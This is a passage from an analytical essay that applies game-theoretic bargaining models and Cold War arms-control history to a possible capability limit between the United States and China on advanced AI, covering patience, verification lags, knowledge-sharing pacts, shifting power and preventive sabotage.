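If both states have a δ of 0.9 and the leader makes the first offer, it gets about 53 percent of the surplus of 20, or 58.5 in total. This is close to Nash's answer, and the small advantage from going first vanishes as the rounds get shorter. If the follower is less patient, with a δ of 0.8, the leader gets about 62 in total. If the two δ values are swapped, the leader gets about 55. When offers follow each other quickly, the leader's fraction of the surplus approaches r_F / (r_L + r_F), where r_L and r_F are the rates at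 which the leader and the follower discount the future. A follower that discounts twice as fast as the leader then gets a third of the surplus. A president near the end of a term might be impatient in this sense, and so might a government frightened by a recent AI accident.

These figures assume that the states keep racing while they talk, and that each gets its disagreement payoff in the meantime. If neither raced until one of them walked out for good, two equally patient states would split the whole 100 almost evenly. The leader's threat to leave and race wouldn't be credible against an offer of 50, because racing would get it only 48. The leader gets its extra 8 because the states race during the talks, which gives it a reason to refuse a pause and the follower a reason to ask for one.

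Rubinstein's model is attractive partly because it has a single solution. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, showed that the model can have several equilibria when the two sides also play a game against each other in every period without agreement. This version is more realistic for AI, because both governments decide how hard to race while their diplomats talk. If there are several equilibria, patience and disagreement payoffs may not be enough to predict the terms.

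### Fearon's two phases

In Rubinstein's model, the first offer is good enough that the other side accepts it at once, but actual arms talks often last for years. Fearon explains the delay with a model in two phases, bargaining followed by enforcement. He allows only two deals, which could be the freeze and the equal ceilings. The first phase is a war of attrition, in which each state waits for the other to give in while both suffer from having no agreement. When one state gives in, the second phase begins, a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. A state that cheats benefits until its rival notices, and then both permanently stop cooperating.

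It is easiest to start with the second phase, because the states look ahead to it. Treat the figures of the worked example as yearly payoffs, and suppose that a state that cheats alone gets 80 a year until its rival finds out. Under the freeze, the follower gets 40 a year if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 80 a year during the detection lag Δ and 32 a year afterwards. At a discount rate of r, it does better to comply if

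rΔ ≤ ln[(80 − 32) / (80 − 40)] ≈ 0.18.

The leader is less tempted to break the freeze, because the freeze already gives it 60. Under equal ceilings, the leader is more tempted than the follower, because complying gives it only 2 a year more than racing. The condition becomes rΔ ≤ ln(32/30), or about 0.065. In both cases, a lower discount rate lets the deal survive slower detection, which is a familiar benefit of patience.

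In the first phase, the same patience makes holding out more attractive. If the follower gives in and accepts the freeze, the leader gains 10 a year for as long as the agreement lasts, which is worth 10/r today if the agreement is permanent. The leader loses only 2 a year by holding out, because it gets 48 from the race instead of 50 under equal ceilings. The follower would gain the same amount if the leader gave in, but it loses 8 a year while it waits.

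For the standoff to last, each state must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting longer. The leader is indifferent if the follower's chance of giving in is 0.2r per year, because the expected gain from waiting a year, 0.2r × 10/r, then equals the leader's cost of 2. The follower is indifferent if the leader's chance is 0.8r. The standoff therefore ends at a combined rate of r per year and lasts 1/r years on average. When r falls, the prize grows but the cost of waiting another year stays the same, so both states hold out longer.

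| Discount rate per year | Freeze holds with a detection lag of up to | Equal ceilings hold with a lag of up to | Average length of a standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 months | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 11 months | 4 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 22 months | 8 months | 10 years |
| 5% | 44 months | 15 months | 20 years |

The last column applies only if neither side gives in at the outset, though one side doing so is also a possible equilibrium. The standoffs are long because the race in this example destroys little value compared with the difference between the two deals. If it destroyed 75 percent of the value, as in Gan's upper case, the average standoff at a 10 percent discount rate would shorten from ten years to about a year and a half. In Fearon's own example, the better deal's gain over no agreement is only 20 percent larger than the worse deal's, and the states settle within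 a year 63 percent of the time.

The time it takes to detect a violation can also determine which state gets the deal it prefers. With a lag of one year and a discount rate of 10 percent, the freeze would hold but equal ceilings would not. The follower would have no reason to hold out for a deal that the leader would soon break, so it would accept the freeze immediately. With a lag of two years, neither limit would hold, and the two states would have no reason to negotiate seriously.

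Fearon extends the argument to cooperation that is useful only until a certain date. The closer the date, the less a better deal is worth and the sooner the states agree. A fixed-length pause that begins when they sign would not have this effect in the model, because delay would only postpone the gains.

In the worked example, the leader is four times as likely as the follower to give in first, although it loses much less by waiting. This follows from the requirement that each side be indifferent, but it is hard to believe as a description of governments. Fearon's second version avoids this result by assuming that each state knows how much it loses by waiting but not how much its rival does. States that lose less hold out longer, so holding out shows that a state's position is strong. The average delay is still proportional to 1/r. Talks end when the first state gives in, after about 0.31/r.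 The article's figure of roughly 1/r is the time at which the more stubborn state would have given in.

The restriction to two deals matters more. Governments can usually split the difference, and standard models predict immediate agreement if they can propose any compromise and know how much each loses from delay. With private information, some models predict quick agreement and others long delays, as Fearon acknowledges. He defends the restriction by arguing that a government may need to win over so many ministries and interest groups that it can rarely make a new offer. This is plausible for AI, where a new American proposal would have to satisfy the armed forces, Congress and the companies. But the only safe conclusion is that talks can last longer when governments give more weight to the future.

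The enforcement phase also assumes that both states can still race after one has cheated. In a decisive race, the state that cheated might win before the other could respond. States that expect the race to end soon have less reason to hold out for better terms, but the threat of a return to racing is also less likely to deter them from cheating.

### Holding out in the early Cold War

Fearon's main evidence comes from arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused inspections because it did not trust American assurances that the inspectors wouldn't spy. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that disarmament was unenforceable without inspections. As the model predicts for such cases, the negotiations weren't serious. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, mostly used them to win over public opinion.

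The United States and the Soviet Union began to bargain seriously where they could check compliance. Six years of talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections, but each side could easily detect the other's tests in the atmosphere, and in 1963 they banned those. Satellites later allowed each side to monitor the other's missiles and missile defences, which made the SALT I agreements of 1972 possible. By then, they mainly disagreed about which missiles to count, what limits to set, and how many defensive systems each side could keep.

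On Fearon's account, monitoring was not the main problem even in the 1950s. He cites a June 1955 memo in which Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles wrote that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, and that "this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles accepted the cost of the arms race because he expected the Soviets to back down first.

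The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues instead that most American officials in this period preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union, so there was nothing to bargain over. He agrees that Eisenhower and Dulles thought the race was costly, but argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not, and that the chiefs could block concessions. Fearon replies that the chiefs had no formal veto, and that the arms talks were part of a larger contest in which Eisenhower and Dulles were waiting for better terms.

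The memo is good evidence that one very influential official reasoned in terms of holding out. It is weaker evidence for the more surprising claim that states hold out longer when they care more about the future. Dulles's argument rested on a belief about Soviet costs, and a government that cared much less about the future could have made the same argument. Both superpowers probably cared a lot about the future during most of the Cold War, so the case offers little variation for testing the claim.

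Fearon therefore roughly compares other disputes. Border conflicts and civil wars, where a settlement should last for a very long time, often drag on for years, while central banks quickly agree on short interventions in currency markets. But a border usually matters more to a government than a currency intervention, and that alone could explain the difference. He calls his assessment preliminary and admits that discount rates are hard to measure. The history supports the effect of patience less well than it supports the general two-stage picture, in which a fight over terms begins once monitoring becomes possible.

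A similar temptation exists today. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have to worry about looking too eager, since the other side may then demand political concessions. He suggests that the more American officials stress the importance of a hotline with China, the more China can show resolve by not answering it. An American government that shared Dodge and Hochberg's hope of five to ten more years of Western control over key AI inputs would have a reason to wait similar to Dulles's.

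### Paying the follower

States can also divide the gains by adding a payment to the limit. In the worked example, the freeze gives the follower 40 and Nash's rule gives it 42, so the leader could keep the freeze and give the follower the other 2 in another form. This would also make the freeze more stable, because the follower would lose more by cheating. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the freeze would survive a detection lag of up to 28 months instead of 22. But the leader may stop paying, or the follower may take the payment and race anyway.

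Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose compensating the follower with knowledge. In their model, two states build up basic AI knowledge through research over many periods. Each discovery has some chance of yielding transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other from then on. Research also occasionally causes failures that hurt both states. Basic knowledge is useful in itself, and a state benefits more from a discovery that its rival lacks.

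Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only the leader is experimenting and the follower receives only technology that the leader has already tried.

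The pact is self-enforcing only for some gaps. When basic discoveries are not very valuable, a large enough gap always prevents a race. The follower either accepts the pact or gives up because it has little chance of catching up. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When basic discoveries are more valuable, a follower that receives nothing will keep doing research however far behind it is. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from this and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. But a follower that is very close would rather try to win than accept the pact.

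The pact holds only in a "Goldilocks" range of gaps that are neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's computed examples, the follower breaks the pact if it is one discovery behind, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more, so only a gap of two works. For such a range to exist, discoveries must come often, each must be unlikely to bring transformative AI, and the stakes of the final breakthrough must be high. High stakes help because they make the leader more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original size in the same example, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader never would. If basic discoveries are valuable enough, the pact fails at every gap.

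Paying in money has a different weakness. The gap widens as the leader advances and the follower stands still. Once the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and would resume research before that point. The leader expects that in turn and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal can unravel from the start. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the follower can take the money and then race. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the follower close enough for its threat to be credible. Money still works under some conditions, including some in which sharing knowledge fails, but it works poorly when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off.

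Neither side needs to observe the other perfectly for a pact to hold. *The IAEA Solution* includes one version of its model in which the follower can do research in secret and another in which the leader can conceal its discoveries. The pact holds in both for some parameter values. For example, a follower may decide against secret research because the cost and the risk of failures outweigh a small chance of winning.

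The results are hard to apply to the United States and China. Finke adopts an American lead of about seven months, which doesn't translate into a number of discoveries, and Stafford and Trager leave open how anyone would count them. They suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. For instance, the United States might share results once they were seven months old.

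The bigger problem is that the pact restrains only the follower, although the same kind of payment could support a capability limit on both states. The leader continues towards transformative AI, and China would have to accept coming second in the contest that both governments may care about most. The model also treats the breakthrough as a prize, with no risk that the winner loses control of it.

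The real-world precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology. Many other states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, so the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee states without weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps provide that technology and checks that these states don't build weapons. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here too, because several of the objecting states were close enough to building a bomb to have some leverage.

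Historians dispute how much the payment mattered, and one, Dane Swango, denies that the treaty was such a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states are more likely to seek nuclear weapons after receiving civilian nuclear assistance, although one of them also finds that treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme. Another study finds that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join. The comparison also makes an AI pact look more promising than it should, because most of the states that gave up nuclear weapons were far weaker than the superpowers, whereas China is the only close rival of the United States in AI.

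### Chips, model access and safety research

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading state could share: the resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The leader could make any of these conditional on compliance with safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats sharing as an incentive for states that are not at the frontier. A close rival such as China needs less help, so it would presumably demand something the leader would rather keep.

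Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer the follower, since the United States restricts their export to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. On that model, states would get chips in return for accepting safeguards. But such proposals rely on devices that would measure or restrict what a chip does, and those devices are not yet reliable enough for a treaty.

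Without such safeguards, chips would improve the follower's prospects in a race. Suppose that a shipment worth 2 to the follower also raises its chance of prevailing from 0.4 to 0.45. The follower's disagreement payoff then rises from 32 to 36, and the leader's falls from 48 to 44. If the follower insists on new terms, the leader gets 54 under Nash's rule. It expected 58 after the payment, so it loses another 4. This is a small example of the commitment problem that arises when a concession changes the future balance of strength.

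Access to models can be safer, depending on its form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for countries in a joint project to share a trained model. Users could send requests to it over the internet, or the project could transfer the model itself to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt it for local purposes. Online access gives away much less and is easy to withdraw, but a follower may not trust it because it is so easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to put pressure on those who depend on them.

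Remote access probably has the same weakness as money does in Stafford and Trager's model. The follower can use the leader's systems but doesn't learn how to build them, so it falls further behind and gradually loses its ability to make the leader keep its word. Handing over the AI model or the research behind it avoids this by keeping the follower able to race, which is what a cautious leader fears. The leader has to share something that preserves the follower's threat without making it much stronger, and nobody has shown which AI technologies would do that.

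Safety research looks like a way around the problem, because the leader also benefits if its rival's systems are safer. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because both sides wanted to prevent accidents and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

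Much AI safety work is harder to separate from other AI work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique, but it also makes the model more useful. Tests for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge can expose sensitive information, and joint projects give a hostile partner the chance to plant hidden flaws. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation, though they don't try to settle which areas are best. These would help enforce a limit, but they may give the leader little to bargain with. If the leader would share them anyway for its own safety, it cannot credibly threaten to withhold them, so the follower has no reason to give up much in return.

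## When relative strength shifts too much for a deal to hold

The worked example has so far kept the leader's chance of prevailing at 0.6. In an AI race, that chance could change within months through a research breakthrough, a new supply of chips or AI systems that speed up AI research. Powell shows that a large expected change creates a commitment problem, because the state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. This problem can make two states fight even when each knows everything about the other.

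### Powell's condition

Suppose the follower is rising and the leader can still act against it. The two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in every period. If both have the same δ, the measure of patience in Rubinstein's model, the stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today.

Either state can use force to lock in an expected share of the stream. If the follower prevails with probability p_t and conflict destroys a fraction d of all benefits, fighting at time t is worth M_F(t) = p_t(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the follower and M_L(t) = (1 − p_t)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the leader.

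To keep the peace, the follower must offer the leader at least M_L(t). In the current period it can give up everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on it will be strong enough to lock in M_F(t+1), so the leader won't believe any promise to accept less. The leader can count on at most what is left over, B − M_F(t+1), and has to wait one period for it. The best credible offer is therefore

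1 + δ[B − M_F(t+1)].

Talks fail if M_L(t) is larger than this. Since 1 + δB equals B, the condition for failure can be rearranged as

δM_F(t+1) − M_F(t) > B − [M_F(t) + M_L(t)].

The left side is the growth in what the follower can get by force, and the right side is the surplus. So a deal breaks down when strength shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus.

For very patient states, δ is close to 1 and a single period's benefits hardly count. If D is the rise in the follower's chance of prevailing, the condition becomes

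D(1 − d) > d.

In the worked example, where d is 0.2, the leader can lock in 48 by acting now. The table shows what the leader would keep if it waited and the follower then used its new strength to bargain.

| Follower's later chance of prevailing | Follower can then lock in | Most the leader can keep | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 32 | 68 | deal |
| 0.6 | 48 | 52 | deal |
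| 0.65 | 52 | 48 | indifferent |
| 0.7 | 56 | 44 | act now |

If the rise exceeds the threshold of 0.25, the follower suffers most from its own inability to commit. When its chance is about to reach 0.7, it would be willing to promise the leader 48 and keep 52, but once stronger it will insist on 56. The leader knows this and acts before the shift, so the follower ends up with 32.

A generous payment before the shift can help if the states are less patient. With δ at 0.9, the leader could take all the benefits in the first period and 44 percent of them from then on. This is worth as much as a steady 49.6 percent, which is more than 48, so the deal holds. With δ at 0.95, the same offer is worth only 46.8 percent and the deal fails. A rise spread over many periods leaves more time for such payments.

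A deal can survive a larger shift in relative strength when conflict would destroy more of the stake. If conflict would destroy 5 percent of the stake, the deal fails when the follower's chance of winning rises by just over five percentage points. If it would destroy 25 percent, the limit is 33 points. If it would destroy 37.5 percent or more, no rise in the follower's chance could make a leader with a 0.6 chance of winning prefer to fight.

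The same arithmetic applies when the leader pulls away. If its chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, it will be able to lock in 72, leaving the follower 28, but the follower can get 32 by acting now. The AI case may be worse, because a state with overwhelming AI might win later with almost no destruction. It could then take the whole 100. A follower that expects this would rather fight now even if conflict destroyed three quarters of the stake, since it would still expect 10 instead of nothing. Whether the destructiveness of conflict discourages the follower from fighting now thus depends on the later conflict being destructive too.

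### Evidence from past conflicts

Long civil wars are among the better evidence for Powell's mechanism. He cites Fearon's count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of war, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's strength, so private information can't easily explain why they keep fighting. A commitment problem can explain it if whichever side lays down its arms has to trust the other afterwards.

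Some leaders have also reasoned in these terms. In November 1937 Hitler told a conference that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he was resolved to act by then. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But a list of wars leaves out the shifts in strength that didn't lead to war. In 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a letter to Dulles whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. The United States didn't attack, although the shift that followed was enormous.

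Powell uses Eisenhower's letter to illustrate a separate problem, the cost of keeping the peace. Eisenhower feared that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two very patient states together spend a larger share of the benefits on deterrence than conflict would destroy, at least one of them prefers to fight. In the worked example, they would have to be spending more than a fifth of everything at stake every year. This danger seems remote for AI today, but it would be less so if both states had to guard their whole AI industry against attack.

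### Conceding a source of strength

In Powell's condition, strength shifts by itself, but a concession can also shift it, as in the earlier example of a chip shipment. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies this problem for territory. In its model, one state demands a division of the territory in each period, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The division in one period determines each side's odds of winning a war in the next.

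Fearon proved that the two states never fight as long as the odds change smoothly with the division, even though every concession invites a larger demand. The demanding state can always make a demand small enough that its rival is just willing to accept it, because the rival still enjoys what it keeps in the meantime. The result is "salami tactics", a long series of small concessions. The more the states care about the future, the smaller each concession has to be.

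Suppose the follower has 40 percent of the advanced chips in both countries and demands more. Each state's yearly benefits are proportional to its share, δ is 0.9, and the leader would lose the equivalent of one year's total benefits by fighting. Equal shares give even odds in a fight, and each extra percentage point of chips adds half a point to the follower's chance of winning. Under Fearon's formula, the follower first demands about 43 percent, then about 45, and its share gradually approaches 70. The demands stop there because the leader would get as much from a fight as from keeping 30 percent forever.

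The outcome is very different if each point of chips adds two points to the follower's chance. A follower that starts with 45 percent then gradually acquires everything, while one that starts with 35 percent loses most of what it has. Fearon calls this offense dominance. It corresponds to a decisive race, in which a small lead gives a large chance of winning. Peace still holds, but one state slowly concedes to the other.

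Smoothness matters because a state can't make a small demand if even a small concession would sharply shift relative strength. Fearon's example is land across a mountain range or river, where gaining a foothold brings a sudden military advantage. For AI, the equivalent might be reaching the number of chips needed to automate most AI research. If the next concession would cause such a jump, the other state may refuse to make it. The division then stays the same if the demanding state can accept it, and otherwise the two states fight.

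How large a jump in relative strength a deal can survive depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, any jump can be enough to cause war, because war is a one-time loss that is small relative to an endless stream of benefits. In Powell's model, war destroys a fixed fraction d of that stream. If the conceding state makes the offers, it keeps the surplus from avoiding war, so the jump has to reach d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the worked example, before it prefers to fight. If the demanding state makes the offers, the conceding state gets none of the surplus, and even a small jump can lead to war.

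For chip exports, this is a reason to prefer small instalments to one large shipment. Instalments don't fully solve the problem, because a better algorithm could suddenly make the follower's existing chips far more useful. There is also no good estimate of how a state's odds in an AI race change with its computing power, so it is hard to know whether the smooth or the abrupt version is more accurate.

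### A limit as the solution

In *Bargaining over power*, a direct reply to Powell, Chadefaux (2011) argues that two states facing a shift in relative strength could agree to prevent it. In his model, each offer divides both the benefits and the capabilities that decide who would win a war. He proves that if there are only two states and both have complete information, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift. The rising state gives up some of its future strength now, and after that it doesn't need to promise restraint because it lacks the means to demand more.

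A capability limit is this kind of offer. In the worked example, a follower on course for 0.7 could accept a ceiling that holds it at 0.65 or a little lower. The leader would then keep at least 48 and have no reason to act. The follower could get up to 52, far more than the 32 it expects from a conflict. So a rising state may have a strong interest in limiting its own growth.

Chadefaux gives many examples of states bargaining over strength. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty removed threatening weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis ended in a deal over missiles that would soon have been operational. India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. In another of his examples, France withdrew its forces ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but war began a few days later. Such an offer may therefore be too small or too late to matter.

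He also assumes in his basic model that capabilities have no value except in a fight, but data centres plainly have civilian value too. If a limit makes the two states give up civilian benefits worth 15, it has to keep the follower's chance below about 0.46 instead of 0.65. A dual-use technology therefore needs a tighter limit than a purely military one, and a tighter limit probably means giving up more civilian benefits.

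Chadefaux relaxes some of his assumptions and finds that war can return when third parties are involved, when domestic politics interferes or when a state can't easily exchange one kind of asset for another. He also shows that Fearon's peaceful result can fail if one state values the future more than the other.

Powell models a ruling party that may gain at home from a conflict that harms its country. Suppose whichever party governs the leading state must give its opponents a fifth of the gains. The current government has a 50 percent chance of staying in power if it signs a deal, and 90 percent if it fights and wins. It will then accept only a deal worth at least 71 to the country. The follower will offer the leader at most 68, so they reach no deal, even though many possible terms would benefit both countries. A government that expects to win elections by winning the AI race might reason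 this way.

### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

The case for expecting preventive action follows from Powell's condition. The first state to develop superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against every other state indefinitely. Nobody could then make it honour earlier agreements. Its rivals might be content if it shared its wealth and left them alone, but they would have to trust it completely. Some might prefer to take a great risk to stop it while they still could.

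In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count war as one of three dangers of racing, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. They think a state would be most likely to attack if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

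Rendall and colleagues are not confident that any of this would happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

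The doubt about science fiction will probably become less convincing over time than the others. Rendall and colleagues themselves think that self-reinforcing AI progress may already have begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. They also quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although he may have been thinking of economic competition more than military power. The doubt about nuclear retaliation seems stronger, because it applies even if leaders take superintelligence very seriously.

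Mazarr gives a different reason for doubt. He expects superintelligence to come unevenly and in many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and products would still need factories. In terms of Powell's condition, he predicts that strength will never shift by more than the surplus at any one time. He adds that most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. A state that sees the race this way has little reason to attack. But he accepts that a single obvious threshold could change minds in both governments.

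### Threatening sabotage

Some strategists want to use the danger of preventive action as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a balance called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no state bids for sole control of superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start by covertly spoiling training runs and, in the extreme case, physically attack data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive.

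In the bargaining model, a credible threat of sabotage would have much the same effect as a treaty. A leader that could reliably hold the follower at 0.6 would never face the choice between 44 and 48. The threat could also give both states a reason to sign a limit, since neither could expect to gain from racing.

Mazarr doubts the threat is credible. He and two colleagues at RAND argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack. Mazarr thinks the doctrine would leave both sides watching each other with near paranoia. He also thinks it gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side's certainty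 that it could retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first.

Powell's treatment of first-strike advantages helps explain why such a balance could be unstable. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, so waiting itself shifts strength toward the rival. Suppose that striking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance of prevailing. The leader then expects 60 from striking first and the follower expects 44. Together they would need 104 to be content with waiting, but there is only 100 to divide. With these numbers, no deal can satisfy both sides once the advantage of striking first exceeds 0.125. Sabotage may well carry such an advantage if it works best against a rival that isn't yet on guard.

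Mazarr would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest in intelligence about foreign AI, avoid falling far behind, and protect its own AI industry from attack by hardening, dispersing and hiding parts of it. This would reduce the advantage of striking first. But hidden and dispersed data centres are also harder to inspect, so the policy could make a later capability limit harder to check.

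### Promising restraint

A state on the verge of a decisive advantage could try to convince its rivals that it won't abuse that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* models this as a signalling game between state A, which is about to gain the advantage, and state B, which can still attack. A is either restrained and would gain nothing by exploiting B, or aggressive and would gain V_D. Only A knows which. A first sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m. B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which would lower each side's payoff by c. If B waits, A gains its advantage and either leaves B alone or exploits it, in which case B loses V_B.

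Let V_D be 60, c be 30 and V_B be 100. Suppose A signals by spending 10 that it can never recover. The signal fails because an aggressive A would also spend 10 to avoid a war and gain 60 later. An aggressive A even has more to gain from avoiding the war than a restrained A does. A later cost fails as a signal for the same reason if A must bear it whatever it does.

A signal works if A loses m only when it breaks its promise, and if m is at least as large as V_D. With a penalty of 60 or more, even an aggressive A has no reason to exploit B, and B can safely wait. The paper considers several sources for such a penalty. A government that broke a public promise would damage its reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a state that dominates the world may not need a good reputation. A more concrete idea is to keep a large stock of American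 chips in a country outside American control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

It is difficult to make the penalty large enough. Chips that are very valuable today might matter little to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a state with overwhelming military power might take them back by force. The paper also considers weapons designed so that they cannot strike first, and AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. These would stop the stronger country from exploiting B, rather than penalise it for doing so. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would find it very hard to confirm that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere.

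Intentions can also change, because governments change and power can corrupt. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive after sending its signal. If the signal no longer deters A after it turns, B loses p × V_B on average by waiting, so B waits only if p is at most c/V_B. With the numbers above, B tolerates a risk of up to 30 percent. If B would lose 80 instead of 30 by fighting a preventive war, it would tolerate up to 80 percent.

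This last result is more encouraging than it first appears, because B doesn't need to be certain of A's goodwill. It only needs to think exploitation unlikely enough that war would be worse. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, an even chance that the United States will get it if so, and an even chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, well below the 30 percent threshold, so China would wait even without a signal. If China became certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the risk would rise to 50 percent. Measures that seem unnecessary now could then become essential, when there might be little chance to negotiate them.

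### Whether a race locks anything in

Powell's model assumes that force settles the division for good. The leader's 48 is the value of a conflict after which the follower's rise no longer matters. An attack on AI projects may not do that, since the victim can buy new chips, rebuild its data centres and retrain its models. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of permanently stopping the follower's rise to 0.7. If it fails, the leader is left with 30 percent of the 80 that survives, or 24. The attack is then worth 36 on average, so the leader does better to accept 44. It should attack only if the chance of permanent success is above 83 percent, which is a demanding standard given the doubts about cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

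An unrestrained race fits the model even less well, because it settles nothing until somebody wins. Racing doesn't protect the leader from a shift that would happen anyway. If the follower will reach 0.7 in a race, the leader should expect about 24 from racing, not 48. A deal that leaves it 44 is far better, so the expected shift becomes a reason for the leader to sign.

The commitment problem comes back if the limit itself lets the follower catch up. If the leader could hold its rival at 0.4 by racing, but a ceiling on computing power would let the follower reach 0.7, the leader would expect 48 from the race and at most 44 from the deal, since a follower that has caught up can threaten to abandon the limit. Dodge and Hochberg's warning that a slowdown would help China catch up is strongest in this case. It assumes that the race would preserve the American lead, which is plausible if AI increasingly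 speeds up AI research and so favours whoever is ahead, but less so if followers can copy or steal the leader's discoveries. Washington's willingness to accept a limit therefore depends largely on whether its lead would shrink faster under the limit than in a race. A limit that slowed both sides equally would be easier to accept than one that stopped only the leader.

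## The speed of talks against the speed of AI progress

Arms control treaties take years to negotiate and AI changes within months, but this doesn't necessarily mean that talks on a capability limit would finish too late. Three speeds are involved: how often the two sides exchange offers, how soon a limit takes effect, and how fast their relative strength changes in the meantime. In the bargaining models, the frequency of offers matters much less than most people would expect. The speed of AI progress matters only if it changes the gap between the two states or the danger of the race.

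### Progress, the gap and the danger

If both states' systems improve equally fast, neither state's chance of winning has to change. In the worked example, the leader could still expect 48 from a conflict and the follower 32, even after a year of large advances by both.

Fast progress can widen the gap, though. Analysts usually measure the American lead in months, and models now improve more in a month than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a state with a seven-month lead has models that can handle tasks almost four times as long as its rival's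 can. If doubling took twice as long, the same lead would mean tasks only about twice as long. Nobody knows how much such a difference adds to a state's chance of prevailing.

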